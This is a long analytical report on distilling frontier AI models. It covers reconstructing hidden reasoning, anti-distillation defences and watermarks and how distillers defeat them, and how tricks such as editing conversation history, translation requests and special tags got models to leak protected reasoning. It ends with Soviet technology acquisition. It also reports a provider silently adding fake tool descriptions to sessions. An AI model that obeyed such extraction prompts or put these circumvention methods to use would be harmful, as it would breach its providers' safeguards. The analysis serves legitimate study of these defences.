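| reasoning reconstructed with the weak helper | 48.3% | 73.2% | 31.6% |
| reasoning reconstructed with the R1 helper | 52.4% | 76.0% | 43.7% |
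| the weak model's own traces | 48.8% | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| R1's own traces | 59.6% | 72.2% | 43.7% |

Llama scored 42.1 percent before any of this training, 52.4 percent after training on reconstructed reasoning, and 16.4 percent after training on summaries and answers. Reconstruction therefore added about 10 points, and most of the 36-point gap between the two trained versions arose because training on summaries made Llama worse. The students may have learned to write something like a summary instead of working through the problem.

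On JEEBench, Qwen scored 28.3 percent with no further training, 31.6 percent after training on reasoning from the weak helper, and 19.7 percent after training on the weak model's own traces. The 11.9-point gap between the two trained versions overstates the benefit of the helper's reasoning, which raised Qwen's original score by 3.3 points.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.4 mini. R1 is about as capable on these tests, and its traces are openly available. Llama did better with R1's own traces than with any reconstructed ones, and Qwen did equally well on JEEBench with either. Reconstruction helps a distiller most when the hidden model is much stronger than any open one. The experiment with the weak helper comes closest to that situation. Qwen scored 10 to 12 points higher there than when it learned from the weak model's own traces, but Llama gained nothing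 on MATH500.

Still, the defence failed. Training a student directly on the summaries and answers harmed it, but they became useful once the reasoning was reconstructed from them. With the R1 helper, Llama reached 47.2 percent from the answers alone. The 10,000 responses from GPT-5.4 mini cost $173. With 15,000 responses, Qwen reached 80.8 percent on MATH500.

Programming was an exception. Training on reconstructed reasoning did not improve either student's performance on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition-style programming problems. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reconstructed reasoning was too much like mathematics to help with code.

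### Why rough reconstructions can be enough

Most experiments measure a student model right after fine-tuning, but a serious competitor would then train it further with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues found that this extra step makes the quality of the reasoning traces matter much less.

The researchers trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a teacher's full traces and another on reasoning reconstructed from summaries. The copy trained on full traces was ahead after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the two performed essentially the same on two sets of difficult mathematics problems, and both did better than a copy that had no teacher. The results were similar when the teachers were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers had no full traces from Gemini Flash 3.6 for comparison.

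The formula for reinforcement learning helps to explain this. If a student fails all 16 attempts at a problem, every attempt earns the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the student learns nothing from that problem. If even one attempt succeeds, training can make that attempt more likely. The borrowed reasoning therefore only has to get the student to succeed sometimes. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation increased the number of problems a student could solve given many tries, and reinforcement learning then improved its chance of solving them on the first try.

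In 2026, researchers also recovered hidden reasoning directly, through a gap that was still open in the Claude and GPT models they used. The gap had been closed in Gemini by the time of these experiments, and Anthropic has reported a steep fall in such extraction.

All of these student models are far smaller than the models of DeepSeek or Moonshot. Their results show that an answer and a summary contain enough information to improve a weak model at mathematics, but not how much a laboratory with a strong reasoning model would gain. Small students still have to learn basic habits, such as working at length and checking for errors, which such a laboratory's models already have. The laboratory would want help from Claude or GPT with problems that its own model never solves, and nobody has published a test of whether reconstructed reasoning provides it.

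A large laboratory could also run much more reinforcement learning than the experimenters did, and its own best model would be a far better helper than their 1.5-billion-parameter model. At least one Chinese developer, Moonshot, seems to have thought the effort worthwhile. Anthropic reports that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces in a later phase of its campaign.

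### Antidistillation sampling

A provider that wants customers to see its model's reasoning could make that reasoning less useful for training another model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this by changing how the provider's model picks each token.

The provider does not know which model a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in for the student. Before serving customers, it calculates which small change to the stand-in's parameters would raise its loss on a set of reasoning problems fastest. It then saves a copy of the stand-in with that change, which makes the copy slightly worse at reasoning.

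Each time the teacher is about to write a token, both copies of the stand-in calculate how probable they find every candidate token *x*. The provider's software compares the two:

$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\log P_{\text{worse}}(x) - \log P_{\text{original}}(x)}{\epsilon}$$

Here *ε* is the size of the change that separates the copies. If Δ(*x*) is positive, the worse copy finds the token more probable than the original does, and a student that learns to write it will probably move in the same harmful direction. The teacher then chooses its next token with the probabilities

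$$P(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\exp\left(\frac{\log P_T(x)}{\tau} + \lambda\,\Delta(x)\right)$$

*P<sub>T</sub>* is the teacher's normal probability for the token, *τ* sets how random its choices are, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The provider sets the strength of the defence with *λ*, and when *λ* is zero, the teacher writes as usual.

Comparing the two copies avoids having to train the stand-in on each of tens of thousands of candidate tokens at every step and measure how much worse it becomes. Savani and colleagues show that, for very small changes, the harm that learning a token does to the stand-in matches the rise in that token's log-probability when the stand-in is harmed. Running two small models once at each step is therefore enough.

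Suppose the teacher would normally choose between two reasonable tokens with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, that *τ* is 1, and that *λ*Δ is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The second token's weight grows by a factor of *e*<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.65, and its probability rises from 30 to 41 percent, which a reader would hardly notice. But if *λ*Δ is 5 for a nonsensical token that the teacher would normally choose one time in a thousand, its probability rises to about 13 percent, and a few such choices can derail a whole trace.

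### What the altered traces cost

On the GSM8K mathematics test, Savani and colleagues pushed a student below its score before distillation while the teacher still answered 70 percent of the questions correctly. Making the teacher's choices more random had the same effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 percent. Their method is much better than random noise, but the unaltered teacher gets about 89 percent right, and no company could sell a model that had lost 19 points to protect its traces.

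Altering traces can also degrade the text itself. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found an average of about 600 repeated tokens in each altered trace and judged about 59 percent of the text to have no meaningful content. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, saw traces that switched languages partway through an English problem. They also found that running the defence's two extra models increased the time for a batch of answers from 25.8 to 89.2 seconds and almost doubled the memory needed.

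Distillers can undo much of the harm with simple methods. When Libon and colleagues deleted the repeated passages before training, the student did better than it had before distillation at every setting that left the teacher at least 70 percent accurate. Re-asking the questions the teacher had got wrong, for an average of about two attempts per question, restored almost all of the student's lost performance at the milder settings. Honest customers who need a correct answer also have to ask again when the altered model gets one wrong, so a usage limit that lets them do this lets distillers do it too.

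Javaheri and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on traces from a teacher whose accuracy the defence had cut by 10, 30 or 86 percent. At the two milder settings, the student almost caught up with one trained on normal traces, and did better than with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, and it also made the teacher useless to everyone.

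### Rewriting, reordering and deleting

Later defences try to reduce the student model's performance without reducing the teacher's. Most edit the reasoning trace after the teacher has written it and leave the final answer unchanged.

Ma and colleagues have a second language model rewrite the teacher's finished reasoning trace. To find good instructions for the rewriting, they have a model propose several, train stand-in student models on the rewritten traces, and use the students' scores to guide the next proposals. Students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20 percent on both GSM8K and MATH. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3 points on GSM8K and 22 on MATH because the rewriting model corrected some of its mistakes. However, the rewriting model had 120 billion parameters and the teacher only 7 billion. A provider protecting its best model has no stronger model to correct it,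 and would have to pay to run a second model on every response.

PART, the method of Ding and colleagues, makes gentler changes. It removes self-talk such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that support it. People often read mathematics in that order, with the lemma before its proof, but a model that learns it has to state each conclusion before working it out. In a small survey, most participants found the altered traces about as informative as the originals. A model with 1.5 billion parameters can do the rewriting with about 4 percent more computation.

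The harm to students is correspondingly milder. On AIME 2024, a 32-billion-parameter student scored 54.2 percent when trained on the original traces and 46.9 percent when trained on PART's. A 14-billion-parameter student fell further, from 43.8 to 25.8 percent. More data did not make up for the changes, as a mathematics-trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored lower with 114,000 altered traces than with 17,000 original ones. But the 32-billion-parameter student still learned a great deal from PART's traces. Its 46.9 percent compares with 26.7 percent for the chat-tuned version of the same model in the s1 experiments.

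TARS, a method from Hartman and colleagues, deletes a few important sentences from the teacher's reasoning and leaves the rest unchanged. It targets sentences that the teacher keeps referring back to, and removes those about plans, doubts and checks before those that contain calculations. The final answers do not change, so the teacher's accuracy on MATH stays at 54.7 percent however many sentences are deleted. The students' accuracy falls as more sentences are deleted. Asking the teacher again and keeping the longest response does not help the students.

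TARS was designed to be hard to notice, but it achieves this only when it makes few deletions. A language model graded the traces for coherence, fluency and completeness, and gave the originals on MATH an average of 4.62. The average fell to 4.34 after five deletions and 2.56 after thirty. On GSM8K, where the traces are shorter, thirty deletions removed almost all the text, and the average fell from 4.89 to 1.06.

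Dao and colleagues return to altering the teacher's token choices, but do most of the computation in advance. Their method, CALA, trains a small add-on that shifts the teacher's probabilities while keeping them close to the tokens that were already likely. The provider no longer has to run stand-in students for every answer, and a batch takes 31.5 seconds. On GSM8K, the teacher scored 79.2 percent and the student 47.3 percent with CALA, compared with 78.9 and 50.4 percent with antidistillation sampling.

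| Method | Change to the trace | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | shifts token choices toward harmful ones | about 89% to 70% (GSM8K) | below its score before distillation |
| Trace rewriting | a second model rewrites everything | up 3 points (GSM8K) and 22 (MATH) | below 20% on both |
| PART | drops self-talk, puts conclusions first | same final answers | 54.2% to 46.9% (32B student, AIME 2024) |
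| TARS | deletes 5 to 30 key sentences | steady at 54.7% (MATH) | falls as deletions increase |
| CALA | a trained add-on shifts token choices | 79.2% (GSM8K) | 47.3% |

The results in the table aren't directly comparable, because the experiments used different students and tests. Trace rewriting has the strongest reported effect, and an attempt to undo it by paraphrasing the traces made the student worse. CALA was easier to weaken. When the distiller discarded the 20 percent of traces that a language model found least predictable, the student's score rose from 34.2 percent to 44.6 percent.

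The published tests of all four newer methods go no further than fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning undid mild antidistillation sampling and might also undo the others, but nobody has reported testing this. The methods also protect full reasoning traces, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer show. Customers would benefit if these companies used one of the methods to show full reasoning again, but a distiller could still ignore the trace and reconstruct reasoning from the answer.

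### Watermarks and fingerprints

A provider can also watermark its text so that it can later recognise a model trained on that text. In one common kind of watermark, the provider's software slightly favours a secret set of tokens whenever the model writes. A reader sees nothing unusual, but a program that has the set can count those tokens and detect that there are more than expected.

This works for identifying text, but a student model doesn't always pick up the pattern. When Ma and colleagues tested one such watermark on three students, asking each one 20 questions never exposed the watermark in the two Llama models but exposed it 88 percent of the time in the Qwen model. An older method that substitutes synonyms flagged nearly every student as a copy, including those not trained on the teacher's text.

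One watermark teaches the student model a secret association between a trigger and a target. The model that rewrites the reasoning traces inserts a statement linking the two into 10 percent of them. The provider later prompts a suspected copy with the trigger and checks whether it responds with the target.

| Student | Detected with 5 questions | Detected with 20 questions | False alarms with 20 questions |
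|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 55% | 99% | 0% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | 98% | 100% | 0% |

The watermark remained detectable after the researchers paraphrased the traces or filtered out the text around every equals sign, and both made the student worse at mathematics. But they assumed a distiller who copies from one teacher and doesn't know the watermark. Zhang and colleagues consider it an open question whether any watermark survives when a distiller trains on reconstructed reasoning instead of the provider's own words.

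Model fingerprints mark the model itself, so that a developer who has published its weights under a restrictive licence can recognise a modified copy. A distiller never has the weights and trains a different model on the original's text output, so a watermark in the text is more useful against distillation.

PART also unintentionally makes altered traces recognisable. Words associated with self-talk make up 2.9 percent of the original text but 0.4 percent of the altered text. Counting those words identifies 88 percent of altered traces and wrongly flags 1 percent of normal ones. A distiller can do the same before training and discard the traces that look altered.

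Even a perfect watermark provides evidence only after the student model has learned from the provider's text. It can show that the model's training data included that text, but not who collected it. The developer may have run false accounts, bought the text from a reseller, or picked it up from the web, as DeepSeek says happened with OpenAI's answers. A provider could narrow this down by giving different groups of customers different watermarks, but it would still need access to the suspected model to query it.

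### Altered answers for suspected distillers

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended altering the outputs that distillers receive. According to a summary by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, companies should "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. ExecutiveGov describes targeted changes that reduce the outputs' training value.

Altering responses is much more practical when a provider does it only to suspicious traffic, because it can then make changes that would worsen the product too much to impose on ordinary customers. Anthropic seems to have tried something similar. According to leaked code cited by Libon and colleagues, its system silently added descriptions of nonexistent tools to some Claude Code sessions. A model trained on records of those sessions could end up trying to use those tools.

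Most customers suspected of distillation may be innocent. The classifier in the earlier example was right about only 8 percent of the requests it flagged, so about 92 percent of the altered responses would go to honest customers. Waiting for several flags before acting would greatly reduce that share, but the distiller could collect unaltered answers in the meantime.

A wrongly suspected customer is worse off with an altered answer than with a refusal. A customer who is refused knows it and can complain, rephrase the question or use another company's model. A customer who gets a subtly worse answer may put it into a program or a research paper, and if they do notice the fault, they will probably take it for an ordinary mistake by the model and not appeal. People who test models for a living would be especially at risk because their traffic resembles distillation, and altered answers would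 make their published scores wrong.

How much an alteration harms distillers and customers depends on which part of the response the provider changes. Altering a reasoning summary does little harm to a customer who only wants the answer, but a distiller can discard the summary. Altering the answer harms both more.

Distillers' quality checks also weaken this defence. For mathematics and code, developers already routinely discard solutions with the wrong result and programs that fail their tests. To pass these checks, an altered output must still give the correct answer while being a poor example to train on. Ma and colleagues achieved this with reasoning traces, but nobody has shown that it works with the short explanations that commercial models return.

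Answers are harder to check when no program can grade them, as in legal analysis, so altering them might do more damage there. Alteration also raises distillers' costs, because once they know that some answers may be altered, they have to check them all, including those bought from resellers. But a distiller who finds altered answers learns which accounts the provider suspects and can switch to others.

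### Output that has to be correct

All of these defences face the same difficulty because the correct and complete responses that customers pay for also serve, with their questions, as examples for fine-tuning. Javaheri and colleagues illustrate this with a researcher who asks a model to prove a theorem. A distiller who wants a model that is good at proofs can send the same request. If the provider leaves out steps, the distiller has to fill them in, but so does the researcher, who may prefer a competitor that supplies the whole proof.

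An answer such as the number at the end of a long calculation reveals little about how to find it, but a proof, a contract or a computer program contains most of the work needed to produce it. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of this when they trained the Llama student on code for programming questions without the reconstructed reasoning. Its score rose from 20.7 to 51.2 percent on a test of short Python functions but fell from 10.0 to 5.3 percent on longer competition problems, so the code alone was not always enough.

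A provider can refuse to answer some questions. Javaheri and colleagues point out that Claude Fable 5's refusal to help with many cybersecurity requests reportedly defeated an attempt to copy its skills in that field. Refusal works because it leaves the distiller with no answers to train on, but it also denies those answers to honest customers. A company can accept that for a narrow and dangerous subject, but not for programming, which is one of the main things it sells.

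Providers can hide even less when the model works as an agent. When a programming agent works on a customer's computer, the model sends commands to open files, change lines of code and run tests. The customer's machine has to receive each command in full to carry it out, and the results appear on that machine too. A record of the session therefore contains every action and its result, in order. The provider can withhold the model's reasoning between commands, but not the mistakes and corrections that show up in the commands themselves. If the tests pass at the end, the distiller also knows that the solution worked.

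Javaheri and colleagues expect reconstruction to work for agents as well, though they tested it only on mathematics. Anthropic says MiniMax was seeking agent sessions.

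## Did the tighter controls of 2026 slow anyone?

The tighter controls probably slowed some developers, though the published evidence is thin. Between August and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made it much harder to extract their models' hidden reasoning, and both published figures for the improvement. On November 26 Reuters reported that safeguards against distillation had slowed two Chinese developers. But the figures come from the companies that built the defences, the Reuters report relies on anonymous sources, and a new American chip rule had taken effect a week earlier.

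### How hidden reasoning leaked, and what Anthropic changed

A model working through a long task needs to reread its earlier reasoning at each step, so providers let it do so while hiding the text from the customer. A distiller can therefore try to trick the model into copying the reasoning out. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes such an operation, which the company first observed in early July 2026. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to get at the protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or entering its databases. OpenAI linked the users to Moonshot, according to Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*.

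Anthropic explained its own countermeasures on October 12. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes them in most detail. With Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after August 31 can no longer edit the conversation history they send back to the model. This stops a distiller from resending old reasoning with a new instruction. Older Claude models cannot read the newer models' reasoning, so a distiller can't pass it to a model with weaker safeguards. Only the organisation that made the original request can reuse Sonnet 5.5's reasoning, which prevents a reseller's accounts from sharing it. The editing rule apparently doesn't apply to accounts opened before September, and those may now be worth more to resellers.

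Anthropic also screens requests with a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to have Claude translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it out between particular tags. The classifier's false-alarm rate is below 0.1 percent, close to that of Anthropic's safeguards against helping with biological weapons. Anthropic sets stricter usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and since September 24 it has also charged them for blocked requests. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

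Some honest developers have had to update their software because of the editing rule, and a few will pay for requests that the classifier blocks by mistake. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. At 4,000 tokens per exchange, one trillion tokens would be 250 million exchanges, almost nine times as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba's operators. Either the named campaigns were a small part of the traffic, or the exchanges were much longer than 4,000 tokens, as they would be in long agent sessions.

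### What fell by 90 to 99 percent

Anthropic's summary refers to "the amount of data harvested by distillers". Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, is more specific and quotes Anthropic as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Distillers could still collect the written answers, summaries and grades even if they lost nearly all the hidden reasoning.

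Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. If a distiller found a method that the classifier misses, measured extraction would fall even though actual extraction had not. Extraction from Claude would also fall if distillers moved to another company's models.

Anthropic's training experiment provides better evidence about lost ability. According to 许, a student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software faults, while a student trained on summarised reasoning solved 71.8 percent. The second student failed on about 44 percent more problems than the first. That is a substantial loss, but the second student is still a capable programmer. 许 does not report what the student could do before training, so we can't tell how much of the benefit remained when the reasoning was summarised.

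### OpenAI's measurements

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, describes defences that combine model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. OpenAI tested its defences by attacking its own models. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier requests succeeded 54.0 percent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent with GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures are averages from in-house tests, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026).

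DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026) reports a second result, though it is a machine-written news summary and so a weaker source. The success rate for extracting the model's reasoning about the request it is currently answering fell from 22.9 to 0.9 percent. A distiller will use whichever route works better, so its best success rate fell from 54.0 to 0.9 percent, a factor of 60. That is within Anthropic's range of 10 to 100, although Anthropic measured what real distillers took and OpenAI measured how often test attacks worked. Google does not appear to have published a comparable figure.

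A distiller who can keep trying can still get traces despite a low success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, one trace takes 1/*p* attempts on average. The table is based on an assumed 4,000 output tokens per attempt, which cost 20 cents at GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million.

| Success rate | Attempts per trace | Cost of 1,000 traces | Cost of 800,000 traces |
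|---|---|---|---|
| 54.0% | about 2 | $370 | about $300,000 |
| 0.9% | about 111 | $22,000 | $18 million |
| 0.2% | 500 | $100,000 | $80 million |

In every row of the table, a distiller could still collect a dataset the size of s1's with a feasible number of attempts. Collecting as many traces as DeepSeek used for its distillations would take about 89 million attempts at a success rate of 0.9 percent. That is more than three times the number of exchanges in the Alibaba campaign, and each attempt could trigger the classifier. The safeguards are therefore much stronger against bulk collection than against small, careful collection. The actual number of attempts needed could be lower, because the success rate is an average over several kinds of attack and a distiller would settle on the most successful one.

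OpenAI also trained students on programming and defensive security tasks. O'Shei reports that students given the exact traces did better than those given summaries, even after a little reinforcement learning. In their mathematics experiments, Javaheri and colleagues had found almost no difference after reinforcement learning. The results may differ because the subjects were different, or because OpenAI used less reinforcement learning, giving the weaker students less chance to catch up.

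O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise automated work, because it often gives the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. OpenAI's new rules also make long sessions less flexible, because if a customer edits an earlier message, the API discards the reasoning that came after it.

### The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. Reuters reported that it had fallen behind, in an article The Business Times ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One Reuters source partly blamed increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. Constantin writes that a person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards had slowed that company's work too.

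The insiders' claim that these safeguards delayed their projects is more believable than most anonymous explanations. It means admitting that their company relied on distillation, an accusation China's commerce ministry has been defending the company against, and people rarely invent an excuse that embarrasses their employer. Still, insiders at a late project have a motive to blame somebody else, and only one person made the claim about each company.

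GPT-6.2 Astra came out only in mid-November. Until then, more than half of OpenAI's own test attacks extracted its best model's reasoning. So if safeguards delayed a model due in November, they were more likely Anthropic's August and September changes or the account bans. DoNews reports that OpenAI has closed thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week during 2026.

The delay that the safeguards could explain is also short, at about a month. Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year. GLM-5.5 is four times the size of the 750-billion-parameter model underlying GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released on November 23, and training runs at a new scale often overrun for ordinary technical reasons.

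### The chip rule of November 19

American export controls had long restricted the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in *The Information* that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to the development of Kimi K3. The US Commerce Department restricted such rentals with a rule that took effect on November 19. Suppliers of American chips to a data centre outside the United States now need a licence if the centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 330 of its newer B200s.

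That threshold still allows distillation. With 750 chips of that class, a developer could repeat all of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 in about eight days, and fine-tuning on a rival's outputs takes far less computing. The rule mainly affects pretraining and the much larger reinforcement learning runs that developers now do.

| | Z.ai | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Blamed on safeguards, already happening | part of GLM-5.5's slip from November to the end of the year | slower work, by an unstated amount |
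| Expected from the chip rule | a further slip, to early 2027 or later | six months between major releases becoming 12 or more, if all overseas access ends |

The longest delays in the Reuters report are therefore forecasts about chips. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, so K4 would arrive in January 2027 after a six-month interval or in July 2027 after a 12-month one. Moonshot would face the longer wait only if it lost all its overseas computing, which the rule doesn't require. The company is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.ai has partly opened its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips.

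There are early signs that the rule has affected the market. The Business Times reported that data centres in Asia were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the hourly price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip had fallen by 7 percent since the end of October. The fall in price may have other causes.

Restrictions on chips and on model access probably each make the other harder to work around. A developer short of chips has more reason to buy answers from a frontier model, and one that cannot get those answers has to find good solutions through its own reinforcement learning, which takes chips. Anthropic said in February that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. It will therefore be hard to tell how much of any future delay is due to each restriction.

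### What a distiller loses with nine tenths of the data

The table assumes that the safeguards reduced whole exchanges as much as they reduced reasoning tokens, and applies that cut to campaigns Anthropic has counted. This assumption overstates the safeguards' effect, because answers are still easy to get. For Moonshot, the table uses the figure Constantin reports from September, which is nearly seven times the February count.

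| Developer | Exchanges counted | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 15,000 | 1,500 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 1.3 million | 130,000 |
| Moonshot | 23 million | 2.3 million | 230,000 |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 2.9 million | 288,000 |

With 90 percent fewer examples, Alibaba's operators would still have had more than three times as many as DeepSeek used to train its distilled models. With 99 percent fewer, they would have had about a third as many. The same 99 percent cut would have left DeepSeek with 1,500 examples, still more than the thousand used to train s1.

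Students usually gain less from each additional example. As a rough model, suppose that every tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points, *b*, to a test score. Then

$$\text{points lost} \approx b \times \log_{10}\left(\frac{\text{examples before}}{\text{examples after}}\right).$$

On AIME 2024, the Qwen student trained on DeepSeek's 800,000 examples scored 22.6 points higher than the one trained on s1's 1,000, which makes *b* about 7.8 points per tenfold increase in examples. Cutting the number of examples by 90 percent would therefore lower the score by about 8 points, and cutting it by 99 percent would lower it by about 16. These estimates are rough because the two sets came from different teachers.

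Restricting the number of outputs a student model can train on hurts it more if it lacks the underlying skill. In Khilar's experiments, cutting the number of questions from 10,000 to 1,000 removed over half of the weaker model's gain, while the stronger model needed only 100 questions. A Chinese developer's good base model is probably like the stronger model in mathematics and the weaker one in long agent tasks.

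A distiller can also choose which traces to give up, and spend its remaining attempts on problems that its own model fails. The defence harms the distiller most when the lost traces can't be replaced, such as successful solutions to problems that no other available model can solve.

### Substitutes for a blocked teacher

A distiller that loses access to one teacher model loses only the difference between that model and the next best one it can reach. Constantin reports that Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's latest releases after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to copy. The switch is good evidence that the safeguards caused Moonshot some trouble, but having other models to distill also limits how much the safeguards can have slowed it. Researchers had found that Gemini no longer leaked its reasoning through the gap they used, so Moonshot presumably either wants Gemini's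 answers and grades or has another way to get its reasoning.

Anthropic had warned that distillers would move to less protected models unless other developers, platforms and hosting companies built similar defences, and it urged them to do so. It also pointed out that they have a financial incentive not to, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. A provider without defences also gains the distillers that its rivals turn away.

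Open-weight models are another alternative for small companies, which can learn a great deal from GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 without asking anyone's permission. But Z.ai and Moonshot, which made those models, need a better model to learn from, so blocking the American models should hurt the leading Chinese developers most. Those developers can buy training environments from American data companies and let their models learn by trial and error, but that takes computing power, which the chip rule has made scarcer.

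Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, argues that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but that bought logs of other people's conversations are harder to cut off. The new safeguards do make these logs less valuable, because an ordinary customer's records contain summaries of the model's reasoning rather than the full reasoning.

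Finally, developers still have all the traces they collected before the safeguards arrived. Those traces lose value as frontier models improve, since the reasoning of a model from early 2026 can't show how to solve problems that only its successors can solve. Stored data may therefore hide the effect of the safeguards for one generation of models, and the effect could be larger in the next.

### How to tell whether the controls worked

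If distillation leads to "significantly shorter AI development timelines", as the NSA, CISA and FBI say, effective safeguards should lengthen them. Release dates are the easiest evidence to collect and to misread. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 three months after announcing GLM-5.3, so a count of its releases shows no interruption, even though its flagship, GLM-5.5, was late. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, the delay has set the company back less than the missed date suggests.

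Changes in the capability gap have a similar problem. The gap on the Artificial Analysis index widened late in 2026 mainly because the best American score jumped. Safeguards might explain why the best Chinese score rose so little, but they cannot explain the American jump.

A better measure would compare developers that relied on distillation with one that did not:

$$\text{effect} = (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}})_{\text{distillers}} - (L_{\text{after}} - L_{\text{before}})_{\text{others}}$$

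Here *L* is the number of months by which a developer's best model trails the American frontier. If the distillers' lag grew from five months to eight while the other developer's grew from seven to eight, the estimated effect would be two months. The subtraction removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as a sudden American advance. ByteDance is the obvious comparison if it really did avoid distilling, but a single company is a poor control group.

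Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, and the timing makes it difficult. Only 80 days separate Anthropic's cut-off date of August 31 from the start of the chip rule, and any large model released in that time probably drew mostly on older data. Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5 will be more informative, because Moonshot depends on rented chips abroad, while Z.ai has at least some of its own. If both companies fall behind by similar amounts, the safeguards become a more likely cause, but if only Moonshot falls behind, the chip rule becomes more likely.

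## What did the Soviet bloc gain by acquiring Western technology?

Nobody has had time to measure how much the safeguards of 2026 slow a competitor, but the Cold War left a longer record. The Soviet Union and its allies copied Western technology for more than four decades, and researchers have since read some of their files. Copying saved them years on particular projects, probably including the atomic bomb. In computers and microchips, which Western companies kept improving, copying sometimes narrowed the gap with the West but never closed it.

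### How the Soviet Union organised the collection

Design bureaus in 12 Soviet defence industries sent requests for Western products to the Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK, a small group of senior officials who oversaw weapons production. The VPK listed the requests it approved, gave each item a priority and a budget, and assigned it to one or more collectors. In the mid-1970s, for example, the Ministry of the Radio Industry wanted technical documents on IBM's System/370 computers, and the VPK gave the job to the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service.

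The fullest public description of this system is *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985), an unsigned report from the U.S. Office of the Secretary of Defense. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, hinted in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* that the CIA had written it.

The KGB shared the work with the GRU (Soviet military intelligence) and with allied services such as East Germany's Stasi. Together they filled 60 to 70 percent of the requests that collectors met in full, and about 90 percent of those that Soviet officials considered most important. The Ministry of Foreign Trade helped fill about 15 percent. Scientific bodies filled about 20 percent through conferences, exchanges and university visits.

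Much of the Soviet collection of Western technology was legal. The State Committee for Science and Technology first tried to buy what it wanted openly and called in the intelligence services only if that failed, according to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982). About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents that arrived each year were unclassified. NASA's published studies alone saved Soviet engineers years of research on their own space shuttle.

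The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services also ran a separate programme to buy factory equipment in bulk. They often used Western traders who falsified export licences or set up dummy companies.

### Requests, projects and savings

The VPK reported its results to the Communist Party's Central Committee each year. The American report uses Soviet figures, some apparently from the Farewell documents, which a KGB officer passed to French intelligence.

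| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Requests issued each year, early 1980s | over 3,500, with about a third met at least in part |
| Requests met in full, 1976 to 1980 | over 3,500 |
| Pieces of hardware collected, 1976 to 1980 | over 30,000, about half of them used |
| Technical documents collected, 1976 to 1980 | over 400,000, about a fifth of them used |
| Military research projects helped each year | over 4,000 in the late 1970s, over 5,000 in the early 1980s |
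| Research costs saved, 1976 to 1980 | 1.4 billion rubles |

The count of projects covers virtually all Soviet military research. Western technology raised the technical level of several thousand projects a year, which might mean anything from a better component to a better weapon. It also let more than a thousand a year skip or shorten a stage of the work, and led about a hundred to change their technical approach.

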